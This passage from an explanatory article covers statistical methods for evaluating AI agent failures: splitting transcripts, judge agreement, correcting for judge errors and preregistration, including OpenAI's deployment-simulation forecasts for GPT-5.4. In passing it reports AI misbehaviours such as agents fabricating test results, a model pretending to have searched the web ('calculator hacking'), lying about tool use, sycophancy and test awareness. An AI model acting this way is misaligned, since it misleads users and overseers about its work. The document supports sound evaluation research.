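The small share is enough because the held-out texts are used only to test whether a description is useful. With 150 of them, a measured accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about seven points, so the description is clearly better than chance. But if the measured failure rate in the same 150 transcripts were 6%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Carlson's ratio therefore works for checking definitions but not for estimating how often a failure occurs.

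*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check on differences between two models. One language model reads samples of their outputs and proposes a difference. Another receives the proposal and a single held-out text, without being told which model wrote the text, and scores how likely it is to have come from a specified one of the two. A proposal that fits only the original samples will not help the scorer distinguish between the two models' held-out texts.

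### Combining several splits

The result of a single split depends partly on chance. Suppose exactly 60 of the 1,000 transcripts contain fabricated results and the cases are spread evenly across scenarios. Even with the same codebook, the rate in a randomly chosen half would usually fall between 4.5% and 7.5%. In *Reproducible Aggregation of Sample-Split Statistics*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2023) find that this kind of randomness is often large enough to affect researchers' conclusions. They propose averaging results over more splits until another set of splits would give nearly the same answer.

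Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, develops confidence intervals for such averages. In the simplest version, analysts train a prediction model on each half of the data, test it on the other half, and average the two results, so every observation is used for testing. The ordinary formula doesn't apply because each half helped to produce both results, but Fava proves that the average still follows a normal distribution in large samples under fairly weak conditions. Intervals based on that distribution can be too narrow when analysts compare two models, so Fava gives a separate method for comparisons.

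Failure categories are harder to average than prediction errors. One of Fava's applications predicts which households in Ghana will be poor 13 years later. The two models may differ, but both predict poverty, and their average error is the error to expect from picking one of them at random for each household. But suppose the readers of half A define "fabricated test results" and the readers of half B define "unsupported claims of success". If the first occurs in 5% of half B and the second in 9% of half A, the average is 7%, which is not the rate of either failure.

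Matching the categories afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because whoever does the matching has to see both codebooks and may also know the counts. Fava's proof also requires the trained model to approach a limit as the data grow. Codebooks may not, since two groups can keep dividing the same failures differently however much they read. Carlson rejects this kind of swapping even for descriptions written by a language model, because there is little reason to expect them to be stable across parts of the data.

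Each split also needs new readers, because someone who has read half A cannot forget it before reading half B. Language models can start each reading with no memory of the last, so repeated splitting is feasible when they write the codebook.

The team can average quantities that mean the same thing in every split. If it fixes its broad categories in advance and uses the discovery set only to refine the coding rules, it can average the rate for each category. It can also combine tests of a shared hypothesis, such as that two versions of an agent behave identically. The team may find in one split that the new version fabricates more test results and in another that it ignores more instructions, but both findings are evidence against that hypothesis.

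Guo and Shah (2024), in *Rank-transformed subsampling*, provide a method for this second case. They call the underlying procedure "hunt and test" because analysts use one part of the data to find a promising test and the other part to carry it out. Averaging the test statistics from many splits makes the result more stable and better able to detect real effects, but the average may not follow a normal distribution. Assuming it does can raise the false-positive rate from 5% to 10%. Guo and Shah instead estimate the distribution by repeating the procedure on many smaller samples of the data. The combined test can show that the two versions differ, but it doesn't estimate the rate of any particular failure.

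### How splits fail

Editing the codebook after the confirmation count is tempting, but it defeats the purpose of the split. Egami and colleagues faced this choice in a survey experiment in which 1,299 respondents read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally and explained what should happen to him. The researchers sorted the explanations in the discovery half into topics and labelled them using three predetermined outcomes: prison, deportation and permission to stay. When they applied the topics to the other half, they saw that some labels were wrong and that the answers suggested further categories. Instead of relabelling, they ran the experiment again with 1,094 new respondents. This time two members of the team labelled the topics independently and reconciled their labels before opening the confirmation half.

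A coding team in that position can publish the original count and explain what is wrong with the category. It can also revise the definition, but then it needs new transcripts, because the old confirmation set has become part of the discovery set. Looking at the confirmation set repeatedly causes the same problem unless some mechanism limits what each look reveals. If no new transcripts are available, the team has to use statistical corrections.

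If some scenarios are near-duplicates, a random split may not produce independent sets. Suppose the team made its 200 scenarios from 20 templates, changing only the programming language or the file names. A random division by scenario would almost certainly put versions of every template in both sets, and the confirmation set would then test little more than whether the agent repeats itself. The team should divide the templates instead, and count 20 independent units rather than 200. Zhu and Pu's benchmark contains pairs of traces that share a task and a final symptom but differ in where the fault began, and they kept each pair on one side of the split. For similar reasons, *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), which draws on failures reported on GitHub, groups reports from the same repository when calculating confidence intervals.

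Information can also leak through the judge. The team may leave the definitions alone but still change the codebook by adjusting the judge's prompt until its labels look right on both sets. Suppose four versions of the prompt are all 90% accurate, and the team tests each on 100 confirmation transcripts that people have labelled. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best one will appear to be about 93% accurate by luck. The failure rate can also shift, because each adjustment moves the labels towards what the team expected to find.

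The team can prevent this by dividing the discovery set again, using one part to write the prompt and another to check it against human labels. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends held-out labels for this check and warns that revising a definition invalidates any earlier measurement of how well the judge agrees with people. A team that rewrites its definition of "fabricated test results" late in the discovery stage therefore has to label more transcripts and check the judge again before it opens the confirmation set.

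## Checking that others can apply the categories

Counting failures in fresh transcripts gives an unbiased rate for whatever the judge is counting. Suppose the coding team's judge finds fabricated test results in 23 of the 500 confirmation transcripts, and a second reader with the same codebook also finds 23, so both report 4.6%. But if only five transcripts are on both lists, the two are mostly counting different things. Developers then can't learn much from the rate about what to fix, and another team can't meaningfully compare its own agent's rate with it.

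### Agreement beyond chance

These two readers agree on 464 of the 500 transcripts (five fabrications and 459 clean transcripts), or 92.8%. That sounds high, but two people who each marked 23 transcripts at random would agree on about 91.2% (0.046² + 0.954²), because most transcripts are clean. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

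Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it is (0.928 − 0.912)/(1 − 0.912), or 0.18. If the two lists shared 15 transcripts instead of five, kappa would be 0.64.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when failures are rare. In a small pilot reported in *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a model judge's safety-risk labels matched the human author's in 72.2% of 54 cases, but in none of the 11 the author marked risky. Labelling every case safe would have matched the author's labels in 79.6% of cases. Kappa was 0.14. The judge was a small model grading a set that included its own answers, so stronger judges may well do better.

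### A failure category that the judge could not reproduce

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, planned to measure how language models fail at school-level maths problems, but the study became a test of the measurement itself. Twelve models answered translated problems in eleven languages, producing 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were failures. Claude Sonnet 5 was the judge. The study focused on "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. The other categories were reasoning drift (a correct start followed by an error that spreads), broken formatting, and a residual category.

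The judge looked for evidence of each failure category separately. It found evidence of more than one category in 50.1% of failures, almost always collapse and drift together. A classifier then gave each failure a single label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. With collapse checked first, collapse was the most common label in all twelve models. When Beesetty checked drift first, drift became the most common in eleven of them. Across the six orders that could make a difference, collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

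The coding team can avoid this problem by recording a separate yes or no for each of its 20 categories, so that one transcript can count towards several. If it assigns single labels, the order of the checks can distort comparisons between agents. In Beesetty's data, the share of failures with evidence of more than one category ranged from 10.9% for Claude Sonnet 5, which judged its own answers, to 72.3% for the least accurate model.

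Native speakers of all eleven languages then reviewed 179 transcripts. They agreed almost perfectly with the judge on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932). On the 142 answers they considered wrong, they agreed with the judge only half the time about collapse, which is barely better than chance (κ = 0.093).

This result alone could mean the category was too vague for anyone to apply. To check, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language rate the same 142 answers. On the 121 answers that both raters labeled definitely, they agreed with each other at κ = 0.659, but neither agreed with the judge above 0.094. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, agreed with the judge better than the raters did (0.333) but agreed with the raters no better than the judge had. Agreement between two models is therefore weak evidence that either applies a category as people would.

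The judge's low agreement with the human reviewers came mostly from its prompt. When Beesetty gave the same judge model the instructions that the reviewers had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the 106 comparable answers. The original prompt defined the category more broadly, including parts of the problem that the tested model had invented. It also told the judge to look for every kind of failure and to grade against the reference answer, and it lacked the example given to the reviewers. The experiment changed all of these together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Both groups of reviewers had seen the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading of the category.

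Examples in a judge's prompt can themselves cause errors. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples given to a judge that assessed answers to questions about videos. A surplus of "yes" examples raised measured accuracy by up to 26.8 percentage points, but an equal surplus of "no" examples did not lower it. A codebook illustrated almost entirely with failures might similarly lead a judge to find too many failures, though the paper did not test this.

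### Defective test items

Beesetty's judge found collapse 1.81 times as often as the first group of native speakers did. Much of the difference came from one round of the test, which contained only two problems. The ratio was 4.18 in that round and 1.17 in the rest of the test.

Both problems asked what percentage of some puppies had spots. The English version stated that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted, but the Bengali and Chinese translations left this out. The reference answer was still 89%, although the translated text supported 11%. All twelve models scored zero on these problems in both languages. The judge labelled 27 of the 32 reviewed answers as collapse, while the two groups of people gave that label to four and eight. An automatic check that compared the numbers in each translation had missed the error because the translations kept every number.

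A coding evaluation could go wrong in the same way. If a scenario tells the agent to run a test suite that the evaluators forgot to install, the judge may record the evaluators' mistake as a failure by the agent. Running the judge on more transcripts from that scenario would only add more of these errors.

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

- Report how often a failure fits more than one category.
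- If each failure gets a single label, change the order of the tests and see whether the ranking changes.
- Have people label a sample independently, and include the hard cases. An early sample from six languages had shown no overall tendency for the judge to find too much collapse, because the first reviews to come back were in the languages the models handled best.
- When the judge and the people disagree mostly in one direction, read the items responsible before reporting the difference as a rate.

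The evidence comes from eight types of maths problem and one main category, so raters may apply other taxonomies more reliably. The checks are still worthwhile because they require few resources. The second group of human raters was particularly useful because, without it, the category itself would have seemed to be at fault.

### Long transcripts and fine distinctions

Model judges can disagree about a category that people apply consistently. Oladri, Priya and Wu (2026) developed six categories for models' written reasoning in *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, and two people agreed on them at κ = 0.906. The people agreed perfectly on "confidence snowballing", where one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning, and on "overcounting", where a model reaches the right answer and then continues past it. In a separate sample, two passes by model judges agreed on none of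 36 cases of snowballing and one of 13 cases of overcounting.

Long transcripts make labelling harder. In work reported in October 2026, Pitre and colleagues asked off-the-shelf models to label failures directly from complete records of debates between agents. The models could sometimes identify broad categories but did poorly on detailed ones, such as those that depend on whether a later reply repaired an earlier mistake. The researchers judged this method too unreliable for their purposes.

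Their own pipeline first condensed each debate into a card listing errors and supporting evidence, then matched these to the taxonomy. Measured against human labels, its F1 score was 0.91 for broad categories and 0.84 for detailed ones. F1 has a maximum of 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly added labels. Breaking the task into steps therefore seems to help. Asking for evidence is not enough, since Beesetty's original judge also had to quote the text behind each label.

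### Correcting for the judge's errors

Even with a good codebook, a judge's mistakes can inflate the measured rate of a rare failure. Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of runs, and the judge flags 90% of real failures (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 98% of clean transcripts unflagged (its specificity). Among 1,000 transcripts, it will flag nine of the ten real failures and about 20 of the 990 clean transcripts. The observed rate will be about 2.9%, and roughly two-thirds of the flagged transcripts will be false alarms. This judge overstates any true rate below about 17% and understates any above it.

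Audits have found errors of this kind. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a safety evaluation of agents with memory, a human reviewer checked a judge's verdicts on 855 pairs of responses. For the responses written with access to memory, the judge made 112 false alarms and missed two violations. The paper therefore treats its reported violation rate as an upper bound.

If the team knows the judge's error rates, it can work back from the observed rate to the true one with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which comes from disease screening:

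true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0288 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1%.

The team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If specificity is estimated from 200 clean transcripts, the paper's variance formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 3.5% around the corrected rate of 1%. With 2,000, the upper limit falls to about 2.4%. For rare failures, most of the labelling should therefore go into clean transcripts.

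Published corrections often rest on far fewer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the formula to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. The judge wrongly matched three of 94 dissimilar pairs of comments, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 9%. That range may be narrow enough for estimating how often a common event occurs, but it is too wide for an event that occurs in 1% of cases.

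### Measuring those errors on unused transcripts

The team should estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity on labelled discovery transcripts that it did not use to write the judge's prompt, because a judge can agree with people less often on new material. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised a prompt for rating texts until DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings better matched human ratings of 540 examples. DeepSeek's agreement with people, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.555 on those examples but 0.350 on 108 others. Kimi K3, which was not used in the revisions, scored about 0.71 on both sets with the same prompt.

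A small overestimate of specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the judge's true specificity is 0.98 but it is estimated at 0.99 from the transcripts used to adjust its prompt, the formula corrects the observed 2.9% to 2.1%, which is more than twice the true rate.

A judge's error rates measured on one model's outputs may not apply to another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers, where Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When both models shared one set of judge error rates, the corrected result put Gemma behind by 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. When the error rates were estimated separately for each model, the interval included zero but ran from −64 to +53 points. One judge's sensitivity and specificity on Gemma's answers added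 up to only 1.09, and the correction divides by that sum minus one, or 0.09, which greatly magnifies any error.

Fiedler prefers a method called PPI++, which starts from the failure rate in a human-labelled sample of the model's own outputs and refines it using the judge's labels on the rest. With a poor judge, it relies mainly on the human labels. In the biology comparison it correctly favoured Gemma, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. Lee and colleagues show that this family of methods becomes biased when the failure rate in the labelled sample differs from the rate in the transcripts being counted. PPI++ is therefore better suited to a random sample, and the Rogan–Gladen formula is better suited to a sample to which the team has deliberately added failures.

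For a failure as rare as 1%, people can check the judge's positives directly. In the example, they would read all 29 or so flagged transcripts and confirm nine. They would also need to read a random sample of the other 971 for failures the judge may have missed. If they read 300 and find none, they can be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than eight in the whole batch. The batch would then contain between nine and 17 failures, or 0.9% to 1.7%. This range is narrower than the one the formula gave even with 2,000 labelled clean transcripts, but it describes only these 1,000 runs.

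## Fixing the plan before seeing results

Before the coding team reports that its agent fabricates test results in 4.6% of runs, it chooses how to divide the scenarios, which judge to use, how to correct for the judge's errors and which category to put in the headline. Readers cannot tell whether the team made those choices before or after it saw how they affected the rate. Preregistration lets readers check, because the team files a time-stamped plan before it sees the results, usually in a public registry such as the Open Science Framework (OSF).

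Researchers in medicine and psychology usually register a hypothesis and the measure that will test it. A team that finds its failure categories by reading transcripts cannot do that at the start because the categories do not exist yet, but it can register the procedure that will produce them.

| Part of the plan | What the coding team could commit to |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Two people read all 500 discovery transcripts separately, then merge their lists |
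| Admitting a category | A written definition, examples from at least two scenarios, and a third person's agreement that no existing category covers them; single cases go in the report without a rate |
| Split | 100 scenarios for discovery and 100 for confirmation, drawn with a stated random seed |
| Judge | A named model version that reaches a kappa of 0.6 against human labels on transcripts not used to write its prompt |
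| Threshold | The agent fails if the whole 95% interval for the headline category lies above 2% |
| Stopping | The team counts failures in 500 confirmation transcripts and adds no more afterwards |
| Comparisons | The headline category only, against one named rival on the same confirmation scenarios |

The stopping rule matters because a team that dislikes its result can collect more data and test again. If it tests 500 transcripts at the 5% level, finds no significant result, then adds another 500 and tests all 1,000, its risk of a false positive rises to about 8%.

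After the discovery stage, the team can file a second plan containing the codebook, the judge's prompt and the headline category before opening the confirmation set. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends this kind of staged registration, provided that researchers write the rules for later stages in advance. In one of the paper's examples, researchers plan to use harder test items if a pilot model scores above 90%.

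Teams sometimes find mistakes in a plan after filing it. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its judging criteria in git, software that records changes to files, before generating any data, and it leaves the original file unchanged if a flaw turns up later. An outside registry gives stronger evidence of the plan's date, because the owner of a git repository can rewrite its history before publishing it.

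### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI registered a plan of this kind for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a model it released in March 2026. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their method has five steps:

1. Sample recent conversations with the previous model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
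2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet in the taxonomy.
4. Add any important new kinds, freeze a grading prompt for each category, and count failures in the simulated replies. The resulting rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, count failures in real conversations with the same prompts, and audit again for kinds that the taxonomy missed.

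The frozen taxonomy had 11 categories of harmful content, such as harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as lying about tool use, or awareness of being tested. GPT-5 Thinking was the judge. The count after release covered about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March.

The simulated replies are the discovery set, and the real conversations are the confirmation set. If the audit in step 3 adds a category, step 4 counts it in the same replies that suggested it, so the forecast may be too high. Step 5 avoids this by counting it in new replies. The problem mattered little for GPT-5.4 because OpenAI already tracked versions of all 20 categories. The study is therefore a better test of a registered procedure for counting failures than of one for discovering new categories.

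### Three versions of the result

The team registered two hypotheses about accuracy and one about failures outside the taxonomy. It predicted that simulation would be more accurate than assuming every rate would stay the same as the previous model's (GPT-5.2), and more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Those prompts are unrepresentative by design, so the team used results from three earlier models to convert test scores into expected rates in ordinary use, which it could do for each of nine categories.

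To score a forecast rate p against K failures in N real replies, the team used this formula:

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

The loss is lower when the forecast assigned the observed count a higher probability. The team averaged the difference in loss between the two methods across categories. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of signs, and the p-value is the share of those combinations whose average difference favours simulation at least as much as the observed average.

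The table gives the p-value for each version of the forecasts, with the number of categories in which simulation had the lower loss.

| Version | Against Challenging Prompts | Against the previous model's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | 0.135 (7 of 9) | 0.642 (11 of 20) |
| Revised forecasts of 20 April, before the team saw the outcomes | 0.0059 (8 of 9) | 0.199 (12 of 20) |
| Corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.047 (6 of 9) | 0.657 (11 of 20) |

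Williams and colleagues describe the forecasts of 6 March as made before release. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, is dated 5 March. The measurement period was due to start seven days after deployment and began on 12 March, which also implies a release on 5 March. The one-day discrepancy does not undermine the test, because the conversations used to test the forecasts had not yet taken place.

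After the release, the team made its simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. It kept the same categories, measurement period, hypotheses, scoring rule and tests. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The new forecasts were therefore blind to the outcomes, though the team did not make all of them before deployment.

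After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors that had both favoured simulation. One affected the estimates from Challenging Prompts, and fixing it made them more accurate. The other was a typing error in GPT-5.2's rate of presenting invented facts as true, which the team had registered as 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

The p-value of 0.047 is below the usual 0.05 cutoff, but Williams and colleagues state that it is not confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The hypothesis that simulation would beat the previous model's rates had no support at any stage. In April simulation had the lower average loss, but the difference was not statistically significant, and after the corrections its average loss was higher. Recalculating the loss from the published rates shows that the typing error accounts for the entire reversal.

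The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been wrong by a factor of about three. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They also found that their audit would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. A method that is good at finding a failure can therefore still misjudge how often it occurs.

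### What registration made visible

Without the registration history, a report could have presented only the final comparison with Challenging Prompts, which was significant (p = 0.047). The history shows that the original forecasts did not reach significance, that the team changed the method after release, and that the lowest p-value depended partly on an error in the competing estimates. It also shows which comparison the team had planned across all 20 categories.

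OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for the public, calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered but does not mention the revision or the corrections. It compares simulation with the previous model's rates only for categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For GPT-5.4, simulation was closer to the real rate in eight of those 11 categories. Nobody knows before release which rates will change that much, and using the previous model's rates as the forecast is by definition wrong by at least that factor in all 11. Simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories.

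The forecasts may still be useful. Across the releases that OpenAI studied, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, which is accurate enough to distinguish a rare failure from a common one. The registered tests show only that the method had not proved better than assuming nothing would change.

The registry records when the team filed its forecasts, but not when anyone first looked at the outcomes. Because ChatGPT conversations are private, outsiders still have to trust that the team didn't look before filing.

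### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers can also run an analysis first and register it afterwards, which is easy with a language model because a trial may take only minutes. To prevent this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers develop an analysis on existing models, register it along with rules for which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards. Nobody outside the company developing that model could have tried the analysis on it beforehand.

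The proposal is aimed at p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. Thomas and colleagues tested it on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models judged whether AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, all presumably written by people. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers counted a result as hacked if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

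Researchers tried 11 configurations that varied the prompt wording, the randomness settings and the number of items per prompt. They ran these on 14 existing models, registered the plan on 25 March 2026, and later ran them on six new models. Across all 20 models, a hacked result did not recur on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews (74%) and 32 of 44 for the diaries (73%). The registered test used Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model to appear. Seven configurations had given hacked results on the model before it, and six of those did not on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for the rate of non-recurrence runs from about 49% to 97%.

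Much of this protection comes from the winner's curse. In the diary task, 27% of hacked results recurred on the next model, but 24% of all the paper's listed valid results also crossed the 53% line. Choosing a configuration because it had worked before therefore gave a researcher almost no advantage. For the reviews, the figures were 26% and 12%, so some of those configurations had a more lasting tendency to produce false results.

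Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not give the same protection. Four of the six new models gave a hacked result with at least one configuration, so a researcher free to try different configurations could still have found one. Thomas and colleagues also checked that the method does not hide real effects. When they resampled the diaries so that the second day truly had fewer calories more often, a test on the next model detected the difference about as often as a repeat test on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

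In these tasks the model was the measuring instrument, whereas a safety evaluation usually tests the model itself. If the coding team registered its codebook and applied it to the next version of its agent, it would learn that version's failure rate. But if fabrication fell from 4.6% to 1%, the team could not tell whether the old estimate had been too high or the agent had improved. The method is better suited to choosing a judge. The team could register its codebook and have the next suitable model count failures in the same transcripts, but the team would first have to measure that model's error rates as a judge.

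### What a plan cannot fix

A team can follow its plan exactly and still report a biased rate. If the coding team had registered its original plan to discover the failure category and count its cases in the same 1,000 transcripts, readers would have known how the team chose the category, but the winner's curse would have biased the headline rate just as much.

Researchers can also register the wrong measure. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, registered an evaluation of six models, then realised that the questions meant to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, did not test a safety property. The registration did not prevent this mistake, but it left a record of it. Gringras filed an addendum with different questions and kept the original ones as a control.

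A vague plan such as "We will look for deception and report notable rates" would permit almost any result. Even a plan to count fabricated test results might allow up to 16 different rates if it leaves four choices open: whether to count by run or by scenario, which of two judges to use, whether to exclude runs that crashed, and whether to excuse agents that later correct themselves.

Such choices can change the conclusion. Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency for an initial number to pull later estimates towards it. Vaccaro combined nine models with different prompts, questions and rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Some showed no anchoring, some the reverse, and others a stronger effect than is typical in people. In Gringras's study, identifying refusals by keywords instead of with a model judge would have created, reversed or exaggerated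 four of five exploratory findings. A plan for a safety evaluation therefore needs to include the judge's full prompt and exact model version.

Dishonest researchers can try many prompts and models and register only the version that worked, or file several plans and reveal only one. Vaccaro's template includes a question about how many prompts and models researchers tried before registering, but they could lie. Registries provide some protection against multiple filings. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicates and that OSF eventually makes registrations public.

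Some researchers doubt that registration is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, an objection Vaccaro takes from Horton and colleagues (2023). Vaccaro replies that registration is more necessary for such cheap, quick experiments, because researchers can try many versions without anyone knowing. The objection is reasonable for public models and scenarios, where a sceptic can generate new transcripts and count again, but not for OpenAI's forecasts, because nobody outside the company can repeat the count.

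Evidence that registration improves results comes mainly from other fields. Vaccaro cites psychology research showing that registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. A reduction in selective reporting could explain this, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful in other ways.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

Gringras describes preregistration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. Most current proposals rely on conferences, journals and funders to change that. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to encourage or require registration of experiments on AI agents and, at a minimum, to make authors explain why they did not register. Funders could make registration a condition of grants, as some already do for clinical trials. Thomas and colleagues suggest a public registry of all registered analyses that use language models,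 which would make it harder to file many plans and report only one.

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, go further and propose making registration mandatory. They argue that policymakers need to be able to tell reliable findings from unreliable ones to regulate AI well. They acknowledge that a mandate would need the agreement of publishers and reviewers, and that AI conferences do not currently require registration. NeurIPS held workshops on registration in 2020 and 2021, but they drew few submissions compared with the main conference.

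A mandate for academic papers would also miss many safety evaluations, because developers publish them in their own reports. Standard reporting formats could cover those. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) includes preregistration in its framework for what an evaluation should report. The working system it describes collects published results automatically and leaves commitments made before a run to separate registries, because published results seldom mention them. Even the settings needed to reproduce a result are often missing, with at least one absent for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the collection.

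Developers could publish forecasts in their system cards and later add the real rates alongside them, as Williams and colleagues suggest. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 already contained some forecasts, including one equivalent to 46.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies. The team's revised forecast in April was 36.5, which was further from the real rate of 63.4.

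## Correcting intervals when no fresh outputs exist

Splitting the outputs and registering a plan both require transcripts that nobody has read. Some evaluators have none, because the developer has retired the model or the only evidence is a log of past incidents. Suppose the coding team has read all 1,000 transcripts and can't run the agent again, but wants a trustworthy interval around its 6% rate of fabricated test results. Selective inference, the branch of statistics for questions chosen after looking at the data, offers several ways to adjust the interval.

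These methods correct for how the team chose what to report, but they don't correct for how the transcripts reached the team. An incident log usually contains only runs in which something went wrong, so the team can use it to estimate what share of incidents involved fabrication but not how often the agent fabricates.

### Widening every interval

The simplest approach is to widen all 20 intervals until they are probably all correct at once. The interval for the headline category is then probably correct too, however the team picked it. The Bonferroni correction does this by letting each interval miss its true rate 0.25% of the time instead of 5%. A Bonferroni interval for 20 categories extends 3.02 standard errors on each side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval, so it is 1.54 times as wide. For 60 cases in 1,000 independent transcripts, the interval widens from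 4.5–7.5% to 3.7–8.3%.

An even split widens the interval by a factor of 1.41, slightly less than the Bonferroni correction does here. If the team reports only one category, Bonferroni gives the narrower interval when there are fewer than about nine candidates. If the team wants all 20 published intervals to hold at once, it has to apply the Bonferroni factor even after a split, so correcting the full batch gives narrower intervals.

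For rare failures, the team should use exact binomial intervals, because the normal formula is least accurate far from the estimate. If a failure occurs in five of 1,000 transcripts, the exact interval at the Bonferroni level runs from about 0.1% to 1.6%. The normal formula gives a lower limit below zero and an upper limit of 1.2%.

The comparison with an even split makes Bonferroni look better than it is, because it counts only the 20 categories the readers named. Like Russo and Zou's bound, Bonferroni has to count every category they might have named. Suppose the readers could have named any of 1,000 equally common failures, whose measured rates vary independently, and they named the 20 that happened to be most frequent in this batch. The highest of the 1,000 measured rates is more than 3.02 standard errors too high in about 71% of batches, so that category's interval, if corrected for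 only 20 categories, would usually miss the true rate.

Correcting for 1,000 categories takes 4.06 standard errors, which gives an interval of 3.0% to 9.0%. Nobody can count the categories that readers might have named, but a team can guess high without widening the interval too much, since going from 1,000 to a million widens it by only about a third. A team using this method should publish the number it assumed so that others can substitute their own.

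### Bounds over a whole collection of groups

Bonferroni also ignores overlap. "Fabricated test results" and "fabricated test results after a timeout" share many of the same transcripts, so their measured rates tend to be too high or too low together, and a correction that treats them as unrelated makes the intervals wider than necessary. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a method that accounts for overlap. It is meant for auditors checking whether a prediction algorithm performs badly for some group of people, and they may choose the groups after looking at the results.

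The auditor first fixes a collection of possible groups and a measure of error, then proceeds as follows:

1. Calculate each group's average error, minus a target such as the overall average.
2. Draw a new data set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, and recalculate every group's figure. This resampling is called the bootstrap.
3. Record how far each figure rose above its original value, scaled so that tiny groups don't dominate, and keep only the largest of these scaled changes.
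4. Repeat this several hundred times, and find the value t* that 95% of the largest changes stay below.
5. Subtract a margin based on t* from each group's original figure to get a lower bound.

With the recommended settings, the margin for all but the smallest groups is t* × s/√P, where s is the standard deviation of the error measure and P is the group's share of the data. A group a quarter the size of another therefore has a margin twice as wide. Because t* comes from the largest change in the whole collection, all the bounds hold at once with 95% probability, so the auditor can quote any of them without further correction.

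In one example, an algorithm had produced a range for each of 4,000 data points that was supposed to contain the true outcome 90% of the time. Cherian and Candès checked this success rate across the input scale, using all 1,275 intervals whose endpoints were multiples of 0.1 between 0 and 5. With 95% confidence, the rate was at least 80.2% in every interval of length 1 and at least 83.0% in every interval of length 2. An auditor could pick the worst-looking interval after seeing the results and still rely on its bound.

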